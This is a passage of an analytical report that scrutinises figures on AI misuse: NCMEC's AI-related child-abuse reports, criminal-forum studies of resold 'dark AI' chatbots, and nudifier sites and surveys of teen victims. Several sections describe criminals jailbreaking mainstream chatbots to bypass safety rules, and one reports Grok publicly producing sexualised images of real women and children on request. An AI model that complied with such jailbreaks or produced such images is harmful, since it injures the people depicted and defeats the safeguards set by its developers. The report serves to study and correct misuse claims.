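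In September NCMEC published its own figures in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025), which said AI-related reports had "soared" from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC did not explain why the 2025 figure was lower than July's 485,000, or how it could be lower than Amazon's and OpenAI's combined reports (455,000). The same post attributed a tenfold rise in reports of child sex trafficking to a new law requiring companies to file them. It offered no such explanation for the rise in AI reports, and NCMEC's senior vice president said that the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

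### One checkbox

Bloomberg published an investigation of Amazon's reports in January 2026, which The Star also ran under the title *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had scanned data gathered from the web to train its AI models, compared each item with a database of known abuse images of real children, and removed and reported any matches.

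Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn blamed the reporting form in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Pfefferkorn had interviewed NCMEC and several companies for an earlier study of how they handle AI-generated abuse images. The form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, ticking it meant that a file was believed to be AI-generated, but companies ticked it for a new AI-generated image, a typed request for one, an attempt to upload a known image to a chatbot, or an old photograph in a training set. Unless a company added an explanation, readers of the report could not tell which it was. Pfefferkorn wrote that NCMEC had known about this for at least a year, and that lawmakers had been misled in the meantime. The press release for a Senate bill had cited the newspaper article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading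 at an alarming rate.

NCMEC replied promptly, and Pfefferkorn added its points to the letter. NCMEC said it had begun a multi-year overhaul of its reporting system that would allow more detail. It said companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to report, so even a better form would depend on what they chose to enter. It also said Amazon had entered very little, not even the file or its digital fingerprint.

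NCMEC's complaint about Amazon is fair, but it doesn't explain why NCMEC publicised the total without warning that most of it came from one company's nearly empty reports. Amazon told Engadget that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). Both accounts could be true. Amazon also helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so the two had plenty of chances to discuss the matter.

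Bloomberg's account that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of known abuse images also soon proved unreliable. Amazon had already admitted to Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. Matching software can accept near-matches to catch altered copies of a known image, but looser settings also flag more unrelated images. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of this problem only the week before.

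Amazon then had people review the reports. The setting was so loose that 99.60% of the 1,098,047 reports from training data in 2025 were false positives. Reviewers confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671. Amazon gave the same numbers in a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley. The company had scanned billions of items, and a false alarm on one item in a thousand produces a million false alarms per billion items.

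### The count without Amazon

NCMEC first published a breakdown of its 2025 reports at the end of March, in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The total had reached 1.5 million, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon. NCMEC has since revised the figures on its web page *Generative AI (GAI)*, which excludes Amazon's reports. Most of the numbers are minimums, such as "more than 7,000".

| Kind of report | March 2026 | Revised |
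|---|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 | left out |
| Abuse material that companies said they found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to make such material | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file, with no typed prompt in the report | 145,000 | 145,000 |
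| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Link to AI of an unknown kind | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 400,000 |

The categories in the March column add up to about 1.43 million, some 70,000 less than the stated total. The unknown category has since grown by about the same number, so NCMEC may have put the missing reports there. Unknown cases make up half of the revised total.

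Only about 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports, less than 0.5%, clearly involve a user who had made or was keeping AI-generated abuse images, which is what readers of the original headlines would have imagined. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a much larger figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, which is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. For most of the 145,000, it is unclear whether the user belongs in that total, because the report includes no typed prompt and it is hard to know what the user wanted the AI tool to do with the abuse image. The upload is serious in any case, since the user had an abuse image.

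Some critics overcorrected, including Pfefferkorn, who concluded that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material. Pfefferkorn relied partly on Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline and had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown showed at least 330,000 such reports. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, the subject of the Bloomberg article.

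Without Amazon, the number of AI-related reports still rose roughly fivefold or more, from at most 67,000 in 2024 to between 330,000 and 400,000 in 2025. The increase may have been larger. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if it ticked the same box then, nearly half of the 2024 total also came from Amazon. These figures don't measure how much the abuse itself grew, because a company that starts scanning its users' uploads can report thousands of cases it would have missed the year before.

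In November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* reported that Childlight, a child safety institute, had used the revised total to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% in AI-related reports since 2023. The arithmetic is correct, but half of the reports in the 2025 figure are of unknown type, and 2023 was the first year in which NCMEC tracked AI. Childlight also warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

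### Victims and labelled files

NCMEC's other figures are better evidence of harm because they don't depend on the checkbox. More than 275 children were identified in 2024 and 2025 as direct victims of AI-generated abuse material. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. NCMEC also describes strangers who, when a child refuses to send an explicit image, make a fake one and use it for blackmail. Others use AI to make new abuse images out of old ones of known victims, and schoolchildren use nudifiers on their classmates. Unlike the FBI's $893 million, the 275 is a minimum, because each case is an actual child and the main error is leaving out children nobody has identified.

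NCMEC's staff also look at the files that arrive with reports, and they labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that sent the files marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated in the same period, although the form had allowed them to do so since October 2023. Companies left some AI-generated images unmarked, and Amazon ticked the AI box on a million reports that had nothing to do with AI-generated images.

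The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit whose analysts look for abuse images online and assess them, reports much smaller counts, which are also rising. It found 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the first half of 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the IWF's counts for still images as 4,512 in all of 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026.

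These counts depend on how hard analysts search and whether they can still recognise AI-generated images. For years they could often identify them by an overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this sign stopped being reliable in 2025. As the fakes improve, analysts will probably mistake more of them for photographs, so the count of AI-generated images could rise more slowly than the real number.

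## What criminal forums show about malware generators

Victims rarely know what software criminals use, but the criminals do, and many of them sell, review and argue about their tools on forums that researchers can read. Much of what the public has heard about malware generators first appeared in advertisements on these forums.

*WormGPT* (Kelley, 2023), a July 2023 post by a former hacker working with the email security vendor SlashNext, described a chatbot for sale to criminals and ended with an offer to demonstrate SlashNext's product. WormGPT's seller presented it as a "blackhat alternative" to mainstream models, according to The Hacker News' *WormGPT* (2023). Other outlets went further. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) said hackers were already using it to write persuasive emails, "significantly increasing the success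 rate of such attacks". *Black Hat AI Tools Fuel Rise in Business Email Compromise (BEC) Attacks* (Basan, 2023) blamed ChatGPT and similar tools for a "dramatic rise" in fake payment requests. An advertisement can't support these claims about uplift and prevalence.

The same month, another security company, Netenrich, found a similar product, FraudGPT, on Telegram. That October, an academic paper, *Decoding the Threat Landscape* (2023), called it "a game changer". As late as April 2025, a research survey, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), described it as "a powerful tool for launching cyberattacks". By then, a team had already published the result of its attempt to buy FraudGPT.

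### What buyers received

For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine criminal marketplaces and forums and found 14 chatbot services, priced at up to $199 a month. They obtained nine of them. They also paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two most famous products, and one other, but never received access and so could not test them. Forum users complained of scams involving both WormGPT and FraudGPT.

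Six of the nine services the researchers obtained ran on OpenAI's models, and one ran on an open model without safety training. The other two relied on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to bypass a mainstream chatbot's safety rules. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the services stopped working.

Lin and colleagues tested the nine services with requests from the sellers' own advertisements. Depending on the service, between 5% and 67% of the requests for malicious code produced a program that compiled, the minimum for a working program. Price did not predict performance. A service that cost $120 a month produced code that compiled for 22% of the requests, while one that cost $10 did so for 57%.

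The services failed at a harder task, exploiting two known flaws in a call-centre program. Of their 50 attempts, 22 compiled but none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. But security professionals judged 26 of 30 simpler programs to be malicious. The 30 came from these services and similar free ones, and all had compiled and got past antivirus scanners.

The phishing emails were no better than what criminals already had. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people dark AI phishing emails, phishing emails from before the chatbot era and genuine emails, all without sender addresses or links. Participants recognised 78% of the dark AI emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. They also mistook 93 of 250 genuine emails for phishing, so they were suspicious in general. The AI emails may have been easier to recognise because about three quarters of them urgently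 demanded account details, money or something similar, compared with 30% of the older ones. Either way, the result doesn't support the claim that these tools were raising success rates in 2023.

Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two WormGPT cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023. They call this revenue "staggering", but 84 payments is not many for a product with that much press coverage. The figure is also not a count of users, because the researchers paid for WormGPT themselves and received nothing.

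The apparent developers of one much-publicised product later complained about the coverage. In a message that Hughes and colleagues reproduce, they wrote that the product was only ChatGPT without restrictions, and that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak. The attention gave them a reason to play the product down, but the tests by Lin and colleagues suggest that they were right.

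WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, and the later chatbots that use the name share none of its code, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Rapid7. Many are thin wrappers around commercial models such as Grok. Criminals also don't have to buy a tool. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counts 11,598 open models without safety restrictions and describes shared instructions for building free substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT.

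Dark AI is usually a resold mainstream model. This refutes the claim that criminals had built something new, but it doesn't mean the products are weak, because a resold model can be about as capable as the original if the jailbreak works. Lin and colleagues tested models from 2023, and resellers in 2026 can offer far better ones. A product's capability depends mostly on the AI company's model and on how well its safety rules hold.

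### The CrimeBB archive

Tests of a product can't show whether criminals find it useful. Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence of that in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The University of Edinburgh's press release, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, describes an analysis of 100 million posts, but most of those had nothing to do with AI.

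A search for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "model" returned 808,526 threads (posts with their replies). Hughes and colleagues kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics. A language model flagged the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding, and about four in five were.

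About 80% of the close reading therefore went to threads chosen for their connection with AI coding. Hughes and colleagues found that these threads alone would have given a misleading picture of AI use on the forums, because other uses were much more common. The imbalance is helpful for studying malware generators, though, because any descriptions by members of successful AI-written malware should have appeared in those 2,603 threads.

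Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence on criminal forums that beginners had learned to hack with dark AI products or made working tools with them. Threads about these products consisted mostly of requests for free access, speculation about the future, and complaints that the tools produced no usable code without expert help. Even at its peak, WormGPT came up in fewer than 25 threads a month. From early 2024 discussion moved to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, and by the end of that year members were complaining that a working jailbreak was hard to find and lasted a week at most. Jailbreaks for open models last longer, because nobody updates the copy on a criminal's own computer, but members found those models slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, take this as good evidence that companies' safety rules make misuse harder.

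Coding assistants had a better reputation, mainly among people who could already program. They saved time on ordinary work, often for a legitimate job or hobby, and replaced web searches and cheat sheets. Beginners struggled because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong or what to ask for next. When one member posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malware, another replied that it would make a threat analyst's job very easy. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware.

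### Why beginners gained so little

Hughes and colleagues attribute this to how cybercrime already worked. Hackers in the 1980s had to build their own tools, but since the 2000s specialists have sold ready-made scripts, stolen access and whole attacks as a service. A teenager who wants to knock a rival's website offline can rent the attack without writing any code. A mediocre script from a chatbot therefore competes with good scripts that are cheap or free. Ready-made tools had already raised the denominator of the uplift ratio, which is what people can achieve without AI.

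Code seldom held criminals back. They had more trouble with the dull work of running a business, such as keeping servers up, dealing with customers, avoiding bans and turning stolen money into cash.

AI made more difference where criminals needed large amounts of text, pictures or conversation:

- **Spam websites.** Members mass-produced blogs to earn advertising money. At the same time, Google's AI summaries were taking away their visitors, so they needed more pages to earn the same amount.
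- **Romance scams.** Some scammers used chatbots to talk to more victims at once, and one described answering messages in a cloned voice in real time. Others complained that lonely men now talked to chatbots instead, or had become so wary of automated messages that a real woman was worth more.
- **Bot farms.** Platforms catch fake accounts by their repetitive behaviour. AI helped operators to vary what the accounts wrote and did, although they still had to introduce the changes slowly and by hand.

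Even these operators often made little money. One member guessed that if 5,000 people on the forum copied a scheme for a fake AI influencer, 4,995 would fail.

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two imagined futures, meant as upper and lower limits rather than forecasts. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese science-fiction series, one person buys a "crime gang in a box", and AI agents do most of the work that used to need a team. Gangs would then compete for infected computers and customers, and cybercrime would change as much as it did when attacks began to be sold as a service. In "Vibercrime", skilled programmers work somewhat faster, beginners flood the market with fragile programs they don't understand, and the business stays much as it was. The name comes from vibe coding, which means describing a program in everyday language and letting AI write it.

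They saw traces of both but concluded that criminals had mostly added AI to existing schemes. They judged that even Vibercrime had only partly emerged by the end of 2025, because they found little sign that AI was lowering the skill barrier, as Vibercrime assumes.

The Edinburgh researchers published a revision in August 2026 with a second sample, which runs to 10 July 2026 and includes 575 threads that they read. From January, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did. Most used it to write ordinary software to support a criminal business, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. A typical member announced a finished program and then found that nobody would pay for it. The Edinburgh headline that AI "fails to make inroads" is therefore out of date, but the finding about beginners still holds.

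### Other forums, and the security companies

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, examined fewer discussions but reached forums that are harder to join, some of which vet their members. They searched for talk about the malicious use of AI between January and July 2025, and narrowed 12,707 threads to 163 conversations on 21 forums. Paquette works for Flare, the security company that supplied the data and the search tools, but the study criticises the industry for exaggerating the threat and cites the 80% ransomware claim as an example.

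Dupont and colleagues counted 27 dark AI products in 50 of the conversations. Only six came up more than twice. Experienced members warned others that several were scams or jailbroken versions of ChatGPT, and some feared that a seller would record their requests or take their stolen data. Members saw more promise in using AI for scams than for malware. In one scheme, a chatbot played the victim so that fraudsters could rehearse. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity".

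In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) counted AI terms in nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large dark web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. The terms appeared in 1,102 of 373,024 posts and comments, or 0.3%. Names of dark AI products appeared 109 times. The hacking community produced 62% of the posts and comments containing AI terms, while the bank fraud and money laundering communities together produced eight.

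Even in the hacking community, only about 1% of the content Sundriyal and colleagues studied mentioned AI, which doesn't support their claim that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge. The 1% may be an undercount, because their list of terms has product names and phrases such as "large language model" but does not seem to include "AI" on its own. The growth is clearer, as AI came up about 20 times as often per month after ChatGPT's release as before it.

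Security companies saw a similar change. Sophos found much scepticism about AI on forums in November 2023 and, a year later, a handful of criminals who had begun to use it, mostly for spam and for gathering public information about targets. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which covers posts from the spring of 2026, describes advertisements for AI voice bots and malware tools, but Sophos tested none of these products. It also noticed more offers since January to hire people who can get AI to do criminal work. These job offers are better evidence of demand than the sales advertisements, because a recruiter is offering to spend money. They also suggest that gangs could not get what they wanted from AI without expert help.

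Rapid7 describes steady adoption of AI as a "productivity layer" for everyday tasks such as translation, fixing code and sorting stolen data. Its analysts criticise the brands as harshly as the academics do, calling most of the names "disposable marketing shells". They pay more attention to the trade in stolen accounts for legitimate AI services, which Hughes and colleagues and Dupont and colleagues also observed.

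The academics and the companies agree that criminals mainly use the same models as everyone else, that most dark AI brands disappoint, and that AI has helped more with fraud than with malware. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Sundriyal and Dupont both drew on the same forum, Dread, which supplied all of Sundriyal's data and 16% of Dupont's conversations.

The sources disagree about beginners. Rapid7 writes that AI lets entry-level scammers run polished fraud in many languages, and supports this with screenshots of sellers' websites and price lists. It also claims that most FraudGPT buyers use the tool for every stage of a fraud, but gives no data on buyers. The two views may be compatible. A scammer who speaks no German can judge whether a German message gets replies, but can't judge whether a program has a subtle fault. AI could therefore have made scam emails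 easier for beginners to write long before it made malware easier.

### Talk and use

Forum posts are an imperfect record of what criminals do. Sellers exaggerate, and people with a profitable method have good reason to keep it to themselves. Dupont and colleagues warn that some posters are undercover analysts who have to keep posting to stay credible.

The volume of discussion is also hard to interpret. Threads about writing spam articles with AI peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues read as a likely sign of success, because people stop asking for help once a method works. Threads about dark AI declined too, but the researchers read that decline as failure. They can defend both readings from what members wrote, but someone with only the graphs could not tell success from failure.

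Many attackers never appear in forum data. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and acknowledge that their results may not hold for closed groups or major gangs. Dupont's study of vetted forums fills part of this gap and found much the same. State hackers have colleagues and budgets and don't need to ask strangers for advice, so forum studies can reveal almost nothing about them.

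Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in AI accounts but no market for AI that runs attacks. They argue that they would have seen such a market if the gains were large, because when a technique works, somebody usually starts selling it, along with guides and technical support. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that criminals may not discuss the methods that work for them.

This argument is strongest for tools that need a supplier and weaker for AI agents, which can carry out a long task and correct their own mistakes. A person who can get an agent to find a way into a network has less need to buy a script, hire a programmer or ask for help on a forum, and so leaves fewer traces on forums. Forum discussion of hacking could therefore decline while AI becomes more useful for it.

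The conversations Dupont studied end in July 2025, Sundriyal's in January 2026, and Hughes and colleagues' in July 2026, so none of the three studies covers the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026.

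## Tests of nudifying apps and surveys of their victims

It is easier to believe that nudifiers do what people fear because anyone who uses one can judge the result by looking at the picture, whereas a beginner who asks a chatbot for malware often can't tell whether the code works. But the public claims go further: that these sites have tens of millions of visitors a month, that one chatbot made three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that a third of American teenagers are victims.

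### What the audits checked

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudifying websites. They started from lists that nonprofits had compiled and added sites from online rankings until no new names appeared. This gave them 24 sites, four of which had gone offline by July 2024. They went through each remaining site as a new customer would, noting its price, what it offered and what it required of the user. Two researchers worked separately on the first ten sites and agreed closely, and one of them did the rest.

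Eighteen of the sites advertised automatic undressing, and nine offered to show the person in a sexual act. Nineteen specialised in women. The cheapest paid level averaged 31 cents an image and ranged from 6 cents to $1. Only half of the sites mentioned that the person in the photo had to consent, and none verified consent. Six never asked whether the user was an adult. Seven required the person in the photo to be an adult, but only in their terms of service.

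Gibson and colleagues did not test whether the sites could do what they advertised, because they thought it unethical to send anyone's photo to potentially hostile operators, even a stock photo or a picture of themselves. They argue that the advertised features show what customers want, and therefore what later versions will provide. Advertised features are reasonable evidence of demand but weak evidence of capability, since the sellers of FraudGPT also advertised features and then delivered nothing to the researchers who paid. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, followed advertisements for nudifiers in the winter of 2025–26 and found that some led to services that failed to produce the promised images.

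The number of sites also overstates the number of different tools. Five of the 20 sites sold access to their AI model so that other sites could offer it under their own names.

A larger study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), found 181 sites. Of the 163 that seemed accessible from the UK on 1 April 2026, only two checked that users were adults. The study was not designed to measure the harm.

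Better evidence that the tools work comes from images people have made with them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) points out that audits of the sites don't look at these images, and it examines nudified images on the message board 4chan. A collection like this can show that some tools work, but not how often they fail, because users probably post their better results.

The audit contains a rough measure of uplift. At one of the 20 sites, a human "expert" used AI tools to make each image for $20, about 65 times the average price at the automatic sites. Before such sites existed, making a convincing fake required skill with photo-editing software or hard-to-use face-swapping programs.

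### Grok's three million images

The most public demonstration came from Grok, a mainstream chatbot. In late December 2025, users of X began asking it to alter photos of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could count them without making any themselves.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. These appeared over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, arrived at a higher figure. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in 11 days, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and scaled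 up:

$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.00 \text{ million}$$

Because the sample is so large, the margin of error is small, at about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. It is proportionally larger for the CCDH's estimate that 23,000 of the images showed children, because that estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500.

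Errors in classifying the images could be much larger than that. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the classification as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both would be true if people checked the software's labels. The total also depends on what the CCDH counted as sexualised, which may or may not include a picture of a woman in a bikini.

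The CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images, not of victims or even of fakes of real people, because a finished image doesn't show whether the woman in it exists or whether she asked for the picture herself. MLex called the images "3 million sexualized deepfakes" in its headline, a term that most readers will take to mean fakes of real people.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, came closer to counting abuse because they also looked at what users had asked for. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok at random times of day. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. A researcher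 then read all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which users said they were the person in the photo.

| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Nine days around New Year | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million (65% of Grok's images) |
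| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person at a user's request | 3% of conversations with an image |

X restricted the feature on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The restriction may well have reduced the problem, but the two studies counted such different things that comparing their figures, 65% and then 3%, can't show by how much. Neither study covers what people made privately in the separate Grok app, which reportedly kept producing undressed images of people after the restriction.

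The 3% may also be somewhat low. To test the AI model, three researchers labelled 100 conversations that it had flagged and 100 that it had not. It had caught about 98% of the cases they recognised, which in a sample this size probably means that it missed one. Unflagged conversations made up 95% of the full collection, so missing one in 100 of them would add about 470 cases and raise the rate to 4%. Fontana and colleagues conclude that they are unlikely to have missed many cases, but a single miss is too little evidence to say whether the real addition is much smaller or several times larger. Images had also disappeared from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the user had deleted them. If all of those conversations were abusive, the rate would be almost 6% instead of 3.05%.

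The requests came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. Fontana and colleagues also report that nearly a quarter were private individuals, but this figure is much less certain because the AI model that sorted targets into categories such as celebrities, politicians and private individuals was right only 52% of the time.

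Alarm about capability was arguably better founded for nudifiers than for any other AI misuse tool. Grok publicly generated sexualised images of real people for users who only had to type a request. Such an image can also do harm as soon as somebody shares it, whereas a phishing email still has to fool its reader and malware has to get past antivirus software. The commercial sites are less well tested, and nobody seems to have published how often they turn an ordinary photo into a convincing nude.

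### From visits to images

Most claims about how many people use nudifiers are based on web traffic. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Graphika, a social network analysis company, had found rising traffic to undressing services. The evidence that visitors were becoming customers was weaker. The services claimed on their own websites to attract many customers, and a Graphika analyst said "They are doing a lot of business."

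The Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied 181 sites that had over 40 million unique visitors a month, with 9 million going to the most popular site. Somebody who tries three sites in a month may count as three visitors, and somebody who uses a phone and a laptop may count twice. The study also included face-swapping, video and image-editing tools, some of which had other main purposes but seemed to lack safeguards against making nudes, so some visitors may only have wanted to edit ordinary photos.

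Many other visitors leave without a usable image. At the time of Gibson's audit, eight of the 20 sites let people undress a photo for free but blurred the result or put a large watermark on it to make the user pay. Suppose one visitor in 50 pays and makes ten images. Forty million visitors would then make 8 million images a month. If only one in 500 pays, the total falls to 800,000, and the traffic data don't show which figure is closer.

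Comparisons over time can mislead too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had earlier counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The later total is about twice as large but covers almost six times as many sites, so the average per site fell from roughly 680,000 to 220,000. The later total also counts visitors rather than visits, which makes the comparison even less reliable. It is better to follow the same sites over time. Indicator found that ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier.

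Revenue should be a better guide, since customers pay for images, but the figures often come from the sellers. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* mentions a service that claimed its affiliate programme, which pays people to bring in customers, had generated $2.6 million in affiliate profits. Gibson and colleagues found that affiliates typically receive 25% to 50% of the revenue from the customers they bring. If the $2.6 million was the affiliates' share, those customers spent $5 million to $10 million, enough to buy 17 million to 34 million images at 31 cents each. Graphika could not verify the claim, and the service had a reason to exaggerate when recruiting affiliates.

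An EU ban on AI nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. Counting visits from EU countries to a fixed list of sites would be a reasonable first check on its effect, if someone also looked for replacement sites. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people made nudified images. It found that a new US law had not reduced the activity.

### "98% of deepfakes are pornographic"

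Articles about nudifiers often add that nearly all deepfakes are pornographic. Thred, for example, puts the share at "roughly 98% of all deepfake content today". In an older version of the claim, the figure is 96%.

The 96% comes from a 2019 report by Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company, which counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. The 98% comes from a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a consumer security website, which counted 95,820. Both are shares of the videos the companies found, not of all deepfake content. Pornographic deepfakes are easy to find because whole websites collect them under that name. A cloned voice on a phone call leaves no public copy, and a platform may delete a fake investment advertisement within days.

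If the 2023 count had been complete, only about 1,900 deepfake videos in the world would not have been pornographic. That was doubtful even then, and the count is no guide to AI-made images in 2026. By the CCDH's count, about 1.6 million of the images that Grok posted in 11 days were not sexualised. Many of them probably didn't show a real person, so they don't give a corrected percentage, but they show how much the percentage depends on what counts as a deepfake.

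The old counts do support the narrower claim that most of the deepfake videos people could find online in 2019 and 2023 were pornographic. Even a correct percentage would be a poor measure of harm, because a million new harmless fakes would lower it without reducing the number of victims.

### How many teenagers are victims

Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child-protection technology, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Six per cent said that, as far as they knew, someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and the rate was the same among those under 18. Two per cent of the whole sample, or 24 people, said they had made such an image of someone else.

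Thorn's press release had a larger number in its title, *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025). As with McAfee's voice-scam survey, an answer about acquaintances can't be read as a rate of victims, but it does provide a check. If 6% of teenagers are victims and a respondent would hear about $n$ other people's experiences, the 12% of teenagers who knew a victim imply

$$1-(1-0.06)^n = 0.12, \qquad n \approx 2$$

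A similarly low number was a warning sign in McAfee's case, but teenagers have much more reason to keep quiet about a fake nude than adults have about a scam call. Only 37% of the teenage victims in Thorn's survey had told friends they knew offline. At that rate, a respondent whose five or six close friends were all victims would hear about roughly two of them. The two answers are therefore compatible, though the 37% comes from just 45 victims.

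Thorn asked 657 teenagers the same question in late 2025, and 4% said yes (*Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025*, 2026). The drop from 6% is small enough to be due to chance, so the surveys don't show that the problem is shrinking, but they don't suggest that it is growing fast either.

In the later survey, more boys (5%) than girls (2%) said they were victims, which is hard to explain given that almost all the sites in Gibson's audit specialised in women and most of Grok's targets appeared female. Boys may make fakes of one another as pranks that never reach a public website. Some boys may also have answered as a joke, and so few respondents said they were victims that a few false answers could produce the whole difference.

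*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a January 2025 survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 36.3% said that someone had made a sexualized AI image of them without their consent, a rate six times as high as Thorn's first figure. 55.3% said they had used a nudifier to make an image, most often of themselves. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* applied the 36.3% figure to teenagers in general.

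There are good reasons not to apply the survey's 36.3% rate to families who didn't take part. Steel calls the survey nationally representative, but the respondents came from a commercial panel that matched quotas for characteristics such as age and race. The survey company showed 9,098 parents the consent form and the questions, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. Families with some experience of the problem may have been much more willing to answer. If none of the other parents' children had been victims, the rate across all 9,098 families would be about 4%, the same as in Thorn's later survey. That extreme case is unlikely, but it shows how little we can infer about the families that declined.

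Parents had put the respondents forward as 13- to 17-year-olds, yet 264 of the 936 who agreed to start the survey gave an age outside that range. Steel excluded those 264, along with 115 who didn't finish or failed the quality checks, but the exclusions cast some doubt on the respondents who remained. The answer scale may have made the results less reliable still. It ran from "never" to "on a regular basis", and four of its five options counted as a yes, so someone who clicked at random would count as a victim 80% of the time. Random clicking can't explain the whole result, because about two in five respondents would have had to do it to raise a true rate of 6% to 36%.

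Steel describes the results as a lower bound because they leave out images made by adults and because victims may not know how widely an image has spread. That would be right if the sample resembled American teenagers in general, but that assumption is the weakest part of the study. Thorn's figures are more believable, but its respondents also came from volunteer panels and needed a parent's permission. Neither survey used a random sample, so neither has a true margin of error.

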